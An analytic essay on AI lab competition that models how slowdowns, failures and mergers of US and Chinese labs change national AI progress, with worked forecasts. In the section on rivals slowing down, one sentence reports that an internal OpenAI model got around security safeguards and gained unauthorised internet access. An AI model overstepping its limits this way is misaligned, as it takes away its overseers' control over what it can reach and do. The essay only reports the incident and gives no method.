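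The Chinese government is pushing labs towards domestic chips. It has required companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200, even after the United States allowed sales, and has encouraged some leading labs to adapt their models to local chips before release. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the new American restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

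### Laws and investors

Labs in the same country also need approval from the same government. Graylin says that Chinese models go through government review before public release, so a stricter review could delay every Chinese lab's next model. US labs face a similar risk, since the government temporarily restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Such rules may affect releases more than research. A country's public models would then fall behind, but its internal ones might not.

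Labs in both countries also depend on outside investors, and a fall in AI share prices could make money scarce for all of a country's labs at once. Alibaba and Google could keep going longer than most start-ups because they have other businesses, so a financial shock would probably reduce the number of labs before it stopped the strongest ones.

### When sharing helps

When labs share methods, their luck is less independent, but every lab may improve. The best-of-several formula from the previous section can be used to compare these effects, again assuming a standard deviation of 3 months for each lab's results.

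| Five labs, no change in average performance | Advantage over one lab, months | Standard deviation of the country's best result, months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the variance is shared | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Shared methods halve the variance from each lab's own luck | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Shared suppliers increase the shared part of the variance to 80% | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Sharing methods sets the country back about three weeks in this example. If sharing also moves every lab forward by more than three weeks, the country's best model improves and its range of likely results narrows. Depending on the same supplier causes a similar delay but widens the range, because one failure can hold back every lab.

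The benefit of shared methods could easily exceed three weeks. Even if a tenfold increase in compute brings only five months of progress, the 7.5-fold compute saving that Mertens and colleagues attribute to shared methods is equivalent to more than four months. Labs would have found some of these methods on their own, so only part of this gain comes from sharing. Foreign labs can also use published methods, so a country may progress faster without gaining on its rivals.

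Distillation from a foreign leader has a more limited benefit for a country that is behind. It makes a very poor result less likely but does much less to increase the country's chance of taking the lead. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

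## When a lab slows, fails or is merged

Suppose a country's leading lab would reach some milestone at time T₁, and the next lab would reach it at T₂. If something delays the leader by D, the country gets the milestone later by D or by the gap between the two labs, whichever is smaller:

national delay = min(D, T₂ − T₁)

For example, if the leader would reach a milestone in month 12 and the runner-up in month 15, a two-month delay to the leader delays the country by two months. If the leader is delayed by six months or closes for good, the country reaches the milestone only three months late, because the runner-up gets there first. In a country with many labs, T₂ is the earliest date at which any lab other than the leader would reach the milestone.

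The gap is usually uncertain, and a forecaster who puts the average gap into the formula will tend to overestimate the delay. Suppose the runner-up is equally likely to arrive at the same time as the leader or six months later. A three-month delay to the leader then delays the country by zero months in the first case and three months in the second, or 1.5 months on average. Using the average gap, which is three months, the formula would give a delay of three months.

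### Followers that learn from the leader

The formula assumes that the runner-up keeps to its schedule when the leader slows down. But a lab that copies the leader's methods or distils its models will have less to learn from. If the runner-up loses *s* months for every month the leader loses, then

national delay = min(D, T₂ − T₁ + s × D)

With the same three-month gap between the labs, the results are:

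| Delay to the leader, months | National delay if the runner-up is independent (s = 0) | If s = 0.25 | If s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The runner-up limits the damage only if *D* is longer than (T₂ − T₁) / (1 − *s*), which is six months when *s* is 0.5. A country whose runner-up mainly follows the leading lab therefore has much less protection than the gap between the two labs suggests.

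Nobody has measured *s*, and it could change. Better safeguards against distillation would lower it, since followers would already be getting less from the leader. *s* could be negative if the leader's researchers, customers or rented chips moved to a rival during a long pause.

If rivals hurry because they are chasing a leading lab, they may slow down a little when it does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

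### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

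Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. How far the delay sets the country back depends on the leading lab's lead over the runner-up at the time. On 1 September, OpenAI was about three weeks behind Anthropic by score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so with an independent runner-up the United States would have lost at most three weeks. On 9 November, after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, the gap was more than four months, so the formula gives the full six weeks.

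However, the gap that matters is between the two labs' next models, and nobody outside the companies can measure it. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in most models' scores, so an outsider may never be able to see the effect.

It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pre-training some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. In that case D could be close to zero. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false public statement of this kind. That is some reason to trust Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't establish how long the delay is compared with the original plan.

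*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to safety-related projects. If they made up a tenth of the people working on capabilities, Greenblatt's equation implies that software progress would slow by about 6 percent. Over six months, that would set Anthropic back about ten days.

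### When rivals slow down too

OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If the leader would have reached a milestone at T₁ and the runner-up at T₂, and they lose D₁ and D₂ for separate reasons, the country reaches it at the earlier of T₁ + D₁ and T₂ + D₂. If both lose six weeks, the country loses six weeks, regardless of the gap between them.

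But a forecaster has to be careful not to count OpenAI's delay twice. It began two months before Anthropic's, so it may be part of the reason Anthropic had a large lead in November.

Labs can slow down together without an agreement. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the state of the race to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers have to slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the labs had no formal agreement, but that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release.

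This lull was short. Artificial Analysis had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 3 September, about two weeks after Siegler's article. The model scored 6.5 points above the ECI record Anthropic had set in early June, almost twice the usual gain over three months. Labs can evidently keep improving their models without releasing any, so a quiet summer is poor evidence that progress has slowed.

A law requiring a delay would slow every American lab at once. Amodei proposes that frontier labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. If all of them had to comply, the second-place lab could no longer shorten the national delay by continuing while the leader waited, and the nearest competitor not bound by the rule would be Chinese.

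### Why the modelled delay is only a few days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how much Anthropic's six-week pre-training delay would affect when dangerous AI capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026) reports a median effect of only two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

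Lifland stresses that Anthropic is delaying one training run without stopping its research. If a lab's researchers keep improving its methods at the normal rate during a six-week wait, the lab then trains a better model than it would have in November. If the improvement is worth the full 1.6 points, the lab is back on its old trend when the model comes out, and the only loss is six extra weeks with the previous model. In practice the lab would probably not recover everything, because it also learns from large training runs and uses its new models for research.

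The small figure is therefore not evidence that a rival would overtake Anthropic during the pause. A forecaster who wants to account for rivals has to do so separately.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland expects this to matter more than the pre-training delay if the company keeps doing it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the two milestones that the estimates are for. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could do nearly all white-collar work.

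In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model for a further milestone, superintelligence. The table shows their results next to Lifland's.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
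| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | – |

For waits of 60 to 90 days, Lifland gives a single figure of about two months for the first milestone and a range of 3.5 to 5 months for the second. The table assigns the ends of that range to the 60-day and 90-day waits. These figures are medians of wide distributions. They assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland considers generous.

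The delays grow from one milestone to the next because the lab has to wait again with each new model, but they grow slowly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that reaching a critical level of capability would take six more generations of Claude. Six full waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, more than twice the 37 days in the table. Gould and Bostock explain the shorter delay by saying that researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

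Häggström considers the promise far too weak and compares it to driving towards a canyon in thick fog at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei earlier wrote about the benefits of gaining an extra year or two. They estimate that even the 60-day version would gain about four months.

If only Anthropic waits, the United States may be delayed even less. Suppose the 14-day rule would delay Anthropic's second milestone by four weeks, and OpenAI, with no such rule, would have reached that milestone one week after Anthropic's original date. The country would then lose one week, or two if OpenAI lost a quarter as much time as Anthropic.

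The same reasoning applies to the whole world if only American labs slow down. A two-month delay fits within an American lead of 6 to 12 months, but a five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. The key question is how much time safety research needs. In his essay, Amodei is more optimistic about this than Lifland and says less about international coordination.

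These calculations matter more if AI is already speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the usual pace, six weeks of progress would be 3.2 ECI points instead of 1.6. All the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

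### Meta's lost year

Meta is a recent example of a failure at a lab that wasn't the leader. The company was already behind its rivals when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It postponed the largest version and reorganised its AI work that summer as Meta Superintelligence Labs, recruiting researchers from OpenAI and other competitors. During the year it took to release a better model, its gap on the ECI grew to 18.8 months.

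Despite Meta's delay, the best American score rose by 8.6 points between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, almost exactly the usual pace. In the formula, the delay changed neither T₁ nor T₂.

A forecast of the best American *open-weight* model would have been much less accurate. Meta had been the country's best-known maker of such models, and developers who built on Llama had to wait for a successor or turn to another model family, often a Chinese one. How much one lab's failure matters can therefore depend heavily on what is being forecast.

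At the end of 2025, Meta had computing power equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips. If OpenAI had controlled those chips as well as its own, it would have had 57 percent more computing power. By the earlier estimates that a tenfold increase in compute is worth 5 to 11 months, this would have put OpenAI one or two months further ahead. That overstates the loss from dividing the chips between two companies, since Meta bought its chips with money from its advertising business that it would hardly have given to a competitor.

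Meta's recovery did not raise the national frontier either, because Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, was still months behind the best American models on the ECI. The recovery gave the United States a sixth lab within a year of the world's best model, which would matter if several of the others slowed or failed.

Meta's recovery shows that a lab can be far behind for a year and come back. Meta could do this because it had profits from other businesses to pay for chips and researchers. A start-up with no new model for a year would have a harder time persuading investors to keep funding it, so a forecaster should not give every struggling lab the same chance of recovery.

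### A prediction of three Chinese winners

The number of labs in a country can change, as well as their ranking. In March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, predicted that three companies would come to dominate AI models in China: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. By then, 01.AI had given up trying to train the largest models itself.

Nineteen months later, the field had more competitors. In October 2026, The Information reported that Xiaomi, Meituan and miHoYo had entered it, and compared this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all developing large language models from scratch.

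How well Lee's prediction has held up depends on what "dominate" means. By usage, ByteDance and Alibaba together handled about three-quarters of the calls to language models on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025. By capability, Lee was right about Alibaba and DeepSeek but missed Moonshot and Z.ai, the other two of China's top four labs in September 2026. Lee could still turn out to be right, since the prediction has no deadline.

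The price war that began in 2024 badly hurt medium-sized firms, according to Lin, and many of these had little to sell except their models. The companies that entered were of a different kind from those that left. Low prices don't keep out a phone maker or a food-delivery company, because it can pay for a model out of its other business and use it in its own products.

Lin puts the number of AI firms in China at 5,100. Most are not labs, but they make it easier for a newcomer to find engineers, customers and a local government willing to invest. Mergers are also less attractive when a provincial government would rather have its own champion than see a company based elsewhere absorb it.

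### Rising costs at the front, falling costs behind it

Consolidation and new entry can happen at the same time because the cost of a frontier model is rising while the cost of matching an older one is falling. Suppose that the compute used for the best model grows 4.3-fold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for any fixed level of capability by a factor of three a year. If the best model today takes 100 units of compute, the two amounts change as follows:

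| Years from now | Compute for the best model at that time | Compute to match today's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 430 | 33 |
| 2 | 1,849 | 11 |
| 3 | 7,951 | 4 |

A lab that can afford 40 units will never reach the frontier, but within a year it can match today's best model. Each year more organisations can match that model, while fewer can pay for the best model of the day. If a lab can afford 100 units now and its budget doesn't grow, it will fall nearly seven months further behind every year, even if it knows all the latest methods.

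This is why the three counts of labs described in the first section can move in opposite directions. The number of labs that can build a competent model rises while the number that could take the lead falls. A forecaster who hears that a country's field is "getting more crowded" or "consolidating" needs to ask which group the speaker means.

The same process has reduced the number of countries in contention. The journal American Affairs notes that Britain and France could still hope to compete several years ago, but argues that only the United States and China can now provide talent, data, energy and computing power on the necessary scale.

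In China, DeepSeek's finances give an idea of the cost. Some reports put its current fundraising round as high as $15 billion, according to Peng. Even the lower figure of $12 billion is about 24 times its annual revenue, which the news site Forkast reports is close to $500 million. Few Chinese start-ups could raise that much. If investors lost interest in AI, the leading group might shrink quickly, while Alibaba, Tencent and the newcomers with other businesses carried on.

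When another company buys a lab, the number of labs doesn't always fall. The merger with SpaceX gave xAI a new owner with more money, but it didn't change the number of labs because SpaceX had no competing lab. The effect on the national frontier is larger when two labs pool their chips and researchers, and larger still when a government pools most of the chips and researchers in a country.

### The merged Chinese project in *AI 2027*

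*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, includes a merger of this kind. In the scenario, the Chinese leadership decides in mid-2026 that the country is falling behind in AI. It begins to nationalise AI research and makes companies share what they know, until the best researchers all work in a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent. The collective has almost half of China's AI computing power and receives more than 80 percent of new chips, which go to a secure zone beside a nuclear power station.

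With half of China's chips, the collective would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimate, about 80 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It would have five times as many chips as any single lab had before, assuming ten labs had shared the country's chips equally. If tenfold compute is worth 5 to 11 months of progress, that increase would be worth roughly 3.5 to 7.5 months.

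The country would also lose some variety. In the earlier illustration, having ten labs instead of one was worth 3.3 months, so the net gain from a merger would be between almost nothing and about four months. China's lag averaged 6.3 months in the first eight months of 2026, so a merger alone would probably narrow the gap without closing it.

This estimate could be wrong about both the gain and the loss. China's chips are surely not divided equally, so its best-equipped lab would gain less than five times its present supply. The loss from reduced variety would also be less than 3.3 months, because labs outside the collective would keep half the chips and one large organisation can try several approaches. With more research compute, the collective would improve its methods faster, so its advantage could grow from year to year.

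*AI 2027* gives China about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, which would put the collective at roughly 6 percent. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the leading chips at the end of 2025. Rented and smuggled chips make the comparison inexact, but China may have had less computing power to merge in reality than in the scenario.

### The case against the assumption

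The forum user Gatlen criticises the scenario for treating the race as a contest between two companies, DeepCent and a fictional American leader called OpenBrain. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta hardly appear. Gatlen quotes Alexander's defence that most industries have a technological leader, and that with AI improving so quickly, a company slightly ahead in time will be far ahead in capability.

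Gatlen replies that this is inconsistent. If a lead of a few months is enough to make other American labs irrelevant, it should make DeepCent irrelevant too. In the scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, which would explain why DeepCent stays relevant. But that explanation depends on the theft succeeding, and Gatlen notes that a rival American lab could also catch up by studying OpenBrain's released models, reading its papers or hiring its staff. Top researchers are also scarce, so the leader can't grow its team as fast as its budget.

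The disagreement is about T₂ − T₁ in the delay rule. This is a gap in time, whereas Alexander's argument concerns the gap in capability, which can become enormous when progress is fast. If OpenBrain stopped and a rival was three months behind, the United States would lose at most three months, however large the capability gap was when OpenBrain stopped. Leaving the other labs out of a scenario therefore makes the country look more dependent on one company than it is.

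Gatlen also doubts that Washington would merge the American labs, because Google, Meta and Elon Musk have enough political influence to prevent it. That argument is weaker for China, where the state can put much more pressure on companies. Lin says Beijing has the legal means to compel firms to do what it wants.

China's leaders may not want to merge the country's labs. They would have to conclude that separate labs waste resources, even though those labs are close behind the American ones with far fewer chips. The labs already share many of their methods through open weights and staff moving between them, which gives the country part of the benefit of a merger. A nationalised project would probably have to stop publishing its best models, and China would lose foreign users and goodwill.

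Johnson (2025), however, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, is a top priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. The city of Beijing and the science ministry have backed an AGI institute since 2020. Lin adds that, under the latest five-year plan, Party bodies must take "extraordinary measures" to make China more self-reliant in technology.

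A state can set goals centrally without relying on a single lab. It can tell several companies to pursue AGI and fund all of them, which is closer to what has happened in China since *AI 2027* came out. Forkast reports that state-backed investors have invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai in the second quarter of 2027, which would be odd if it were about to become the centre of a national project. Gul says the companies compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals.

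The scenario's date has therefore passed without the merger. This counts against the timing more than the idea, since a shock such as a complete loss of foreign chips or a sudden American lead could still persuade Beijing to merge the labs. Chips would be the easiest part to merge. The state already requires companies to get approval for some Nvidia purchases, and it could send most of the domestic supply to one lab well before it moved any researchers. A forecaster who sees chip allocations shift this way should raise the probability of a merged project, even if the companies still have separate names.

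## Putting the structure into a forecast

Analysts can forecast a country's AI progress in three ways. They can extend the trend of its best model, forecast each lab and take the highest result, or work from national totals such as chips and money. All three involve an assumption about the number of labs, even if the forecaster never states it.

### What each method assumes about the labs

Extending the past trend is the forecasting method that needs the least data. According to Epoch AI, China's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 139.7 in January 2025 to 157.3 in July 2026, or about 12 points a year. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all held the Chinese record in that period, so the trend already includes the benefit of having several labs. Extending it assumes that China will keep about as many strong labs and that they will stay about as independent, because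 a line fitted to past scores doesn't account for labs closing later.

Forecasting each lab separately makes the number of labs explicit, but the results are easy to combine wrongly. Suppose a forecaster expects each of three labs to reach 170 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points and independent errors. The highest of the three forecasts is 170, but the best lab's expected score is about 172.5 by the best-of-several formula. The forecaster also has to allow for labs that aren't on the list yet.

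The third method treats a country as a single actor with a budget. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, for example, compare democracies and China as blocs and call compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at about nine to one.

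A forecaster can estimate a lag from these totals only by assuming how each country divides its chips. The table uses the ratio of 7.2 and the earlier estimate that ten times as much compute is worth 5 to 11 months of progress.

| Division of the chips | Compute of the best American lab relative to the best Chinese lab | Implied Chinese lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| Each country has one lab | 7.2 times | 4 to 9 |
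| Five equal American labs, ten equal Chinese labs | 14.4 times | 6 to 13 |
| Five equal American labs, one Chinese lab | 1.4 times | 1 to 2 |

Parrack considers the last case, in which China pools its compute and the United States can't, as an objection to relying on the American advantage. China's actual lag in the first eight months of 2026 averaged 6.3 months, which fits either of the first two rows.

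Forecasters can still use national inputs, such as chip supply, to anticipate changes that a trend line would miss. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. It also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025. These figures suggest that China may find it harder to keep up the pace that a trend line projects.

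### The Kimi K3 projections

scaling01 used the first two methods shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The analysis gives two kinds of estimate for the backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago American labs had K3's level of capability. A range comes from the release dates of the American models just below and just above K3, and a single figure comes from trend lines fitted to each country's best models.

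| | Epoch Capabilities Index | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from neighbouring models, months | 4.4 to 5.3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Gap from trend lines, months | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Does China overtake the United States if the trends continue? | No | In late 2027 |

The two indices disagree partly because they test different things. Agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index by weight, and K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that was then seven months old. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability.

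For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners. Mythos Preview had no public ECI score, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's internal index and got 161, with a 90 percent range of 158 to 166.

| Trend used | Date of reaching 161 | Months after Mythos Preview | 90 percent range, months |
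|---|---|---|---|
| China's best models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7 to 14.4 |
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6 to 12.5 |

These projections can't all be right. China's best model is at least as good as Moonshot's, so if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, China can't first reach it in March. The national trend is slower because it is fitted to a different set of models.

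Taking the lab projections at face value would make the national date even earlier. If the two labs' errors were independent, the median date for the first of them to reach 161 would be around 8 December, two weeks before either lab's central estimate.

Anthropic employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, so counting from then would add about six weeks to every gap.

### Why the fastest lab tends to slow down

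As scaling01 acknowledges, another problem with the lab projections is that Moonshot and Z.ai were the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, and their risky bets had paid off. A lab's measured rate of improvement reflects partly lasting ability and partly luck, such as releasing a strong model just before the data end, so choosing the fastest lab afterwards tends to select the luckiest one.

Suppose four labs all improve at 12 points a year, but luck and measurement error shift each lab's measured rate up or down by about 3 points (one standard deviation). On average, the fastest of the four will appear to improve by 15.1 points a year. A forecaster who extends that line for a year will overestimate the lab's score by about 3 points.

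A better forecast moves the measured speed back towards the average:

expected future speed = average speed + w × (measured speed − average speed)

Here *w* is the share of the differences between labs that comes from lasting causes. Z.ai's measured speed was 16.2 points a year. If the average is 12 and *w* is one half, its expected future speed is 14.1.

In Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September, DeepSeek's best score rose by 5.9 points in the six weeks after K3's release and Alibaba's rose by 2.9, while Moonshot and Z.ai didn't improve theirs. A forecaster who had followed only the two fastest labs would have missed both gains, though six weeks is too short to judge a lab's speed, especially just after a big release.

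Fast labs slow down on average, but some really have found something better and keep up their pace, as Anthropic did. It had the steepest trend of any lab in the analysis, at 18.1 points a year, or 25 if Mythos Preview is included. It gained 11.5 points in the five months between Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which is an even faster pace.

### How the projections have held up

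In Epoch AI's later data, K3 scores 157.3, up from the preliminary 155.5 that scaling01 used. K3 still falls between the same two OpenAI models, so the backward-looking range doesn't change. But if Moonshot's trend starts from the higher score, it reaches 161 two months earlier, around 21 October.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. According to Raschka, it scores 337 on the Progress Index, another scale from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first proprietary model to reach that score, so K3.1 Pro ranks above the earlier Claude Fable 5 on that index. Since Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, K3.1 Pro has probably passed the estimated level of Mythos Preview. That would put the forward-looking gap at about six and a half months, shorter than either lab projection and well below the 11 months from the national trend. An ECI score for K3.1 Pro would be better evidence, since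 K3 looked stronger on Artificial Analysis' scales than on the ECI.

scaling01 projected from lab trends that China's Moonshot would pass Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027, but that looks much less certain. In early September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader, according to Mozilla. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that new American models then widened the gap to 12 points, and that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro cut it back to three. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind again, according to EconoTimes.

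Artificial Analysis also changed the tests in its index during this period, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a trend line fitted in late October would have looked very different from one fitted in December.

K3.1 Pro's rank depended on timing in the same way. In October it scored 55 and ranked fourth overall, as Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* shows. It scored two points above GPT-6 Astra, according to 송 (2026) on the South Korean news site Wikitree. Astra had the highest ECI in the world at the time, so which country's model ranked higher depended on the index.

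### A model with one leading lab

Most of the forecasts above extend past scores. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead simulates how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. The model follows a single project that is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and has three stages:

- **Coding.** The model extends the METR time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, until AI can replace the project's whole coding staff. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and labour, for help from AI itself, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.
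- **Research taste.** AI becomes better at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the project's best human researcher.
- **Self-improvement.** AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The METR trend comes from the best models of several labs, but the compute and staff in the simulation belong to one project. The starting trend therefore already includes the benefit of competition. If a country lost all but one of its labs, the trend might slow, but the simulation wouldn't show this unless the user changed the settings.

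Modeling a country as a single project can be a good approximation. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, so a forecast for OpenAI would have been close to a forecast for the United States. An OpenAI forecast would have worked less well in November, when Anthropic had a five-point lead. The user has to know which lab to follow, or treat the single project as whichever lab is in front at the time.

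The project's policy explorer, a tool for testing slowdowns, can include more than one lab. An example that Lifland links to has an American entry called "Leading lab" and a Chinese entry. A setup with one lab per country can represent a race between countries, but not a second American lab taking over when the first pauses.

The two countries' labs also affect each other. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

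Adding a second lab would change the model's dates less than changing some of its other assumptions. If two equal labs had independent arrival dates, each with a standard deviation of six months, the earlier of the two would arrive 3.4 months sooner on average than either lab alone. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter, how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes, can move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That uncertainty applies to every lab, so adding labs does little to reduce it.

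### How accurate have forecasts been?

Few forecasts about leading labs or countries can be checked yet. One exception is the prediction of K3's ECI score, which was 157.3.

| Source of the prediction | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| scaling01's online community | 158 to 159 |
| scaling01's own guess | 156 to 157 |
| Teortaxes, another online commentator | 157 to 158 |
| Conversion from the Artificial Analysis index | 158.3 |
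| Calculation from the first benchmark results | 155.5 |

Teortaxes was right, and even scaling01's guess was closer than the score calculated from partial results. One model isn't enough to rank the forecasters, but this case shows that an early score can be off by nearly two points, or about six weeks of American progress.

State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will take first place on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena or the Artificial Analysis index. The report's page shows Chinese models in LMArena's top five, but none that has taken and held first place. K3.1 Pro reached only fourth place in October. K3 led a leaderboard for building web pages, but the prediction excludes narrow wins.

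Forecasts of AGI have a longer record, though they concern when it will arrive, not who will build it. The AI Futures Project's first model put the automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, and the 2025 version moved this to about 2032. By late 2026, every forecaster in the group expected AI to automate all AI research, a harder milestone, in 2027 unless labs deliberately slowed down. The estimate moved several years later and then back again in about a year and a half.

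*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, finds that the field has too few resolved forecasts to know which forecasters are well calibrated. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance, for example, happen about 30 percent of the time. The review also notes that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years and that nobody has independently validated the most influential models. It recommends conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different policy, because these are more useful to decision-makers than a single probability.

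### A worked forecast: will a Chinese lab match Claude Fable 5.2?

Claude Fable 5.2 was the best public model in early December 2026, with an ECI of 174. Suppose a forecaster wants to know on 5 December whether any Chinese lab will match it within nine months, by 5 September 2027.

The question needs exact rules. A lab counts as Chinese if its parent company is Chinese. Its model can be open or closed, but the public must be able to use it by the deadline. A fine-tuned version of a foreign model doesn't count. The model's central ECI estimate must be at least as high as Fable 5.2's in the same version of the index. The version must be the same because, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, Epoch may change the two reference scores that fix the scale.

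The choice of index can also change which lab is the favourite. For instance, Barry finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

A forecast can start from past records. The table shows how long Chinese labs took to match each American record from September 2024 to February 2026.

| American record | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months |
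|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
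| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

Chinese labs matched nine of the ten records within nine months. Three later records were still unmatched on 1 September, but none was more than six months old.

Fable 5.2 was an unusually large advance, though, so a forecast of 90 percent would be far too high. Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above the American trend, or just over five months of progress. The deadline is 9.9 months after its release, so matching its score by then is about as hard as matching an ordinary record within 4.7 months. Chinese labs did that for only two of the ten records, which suggests a probability of about 20 percent.

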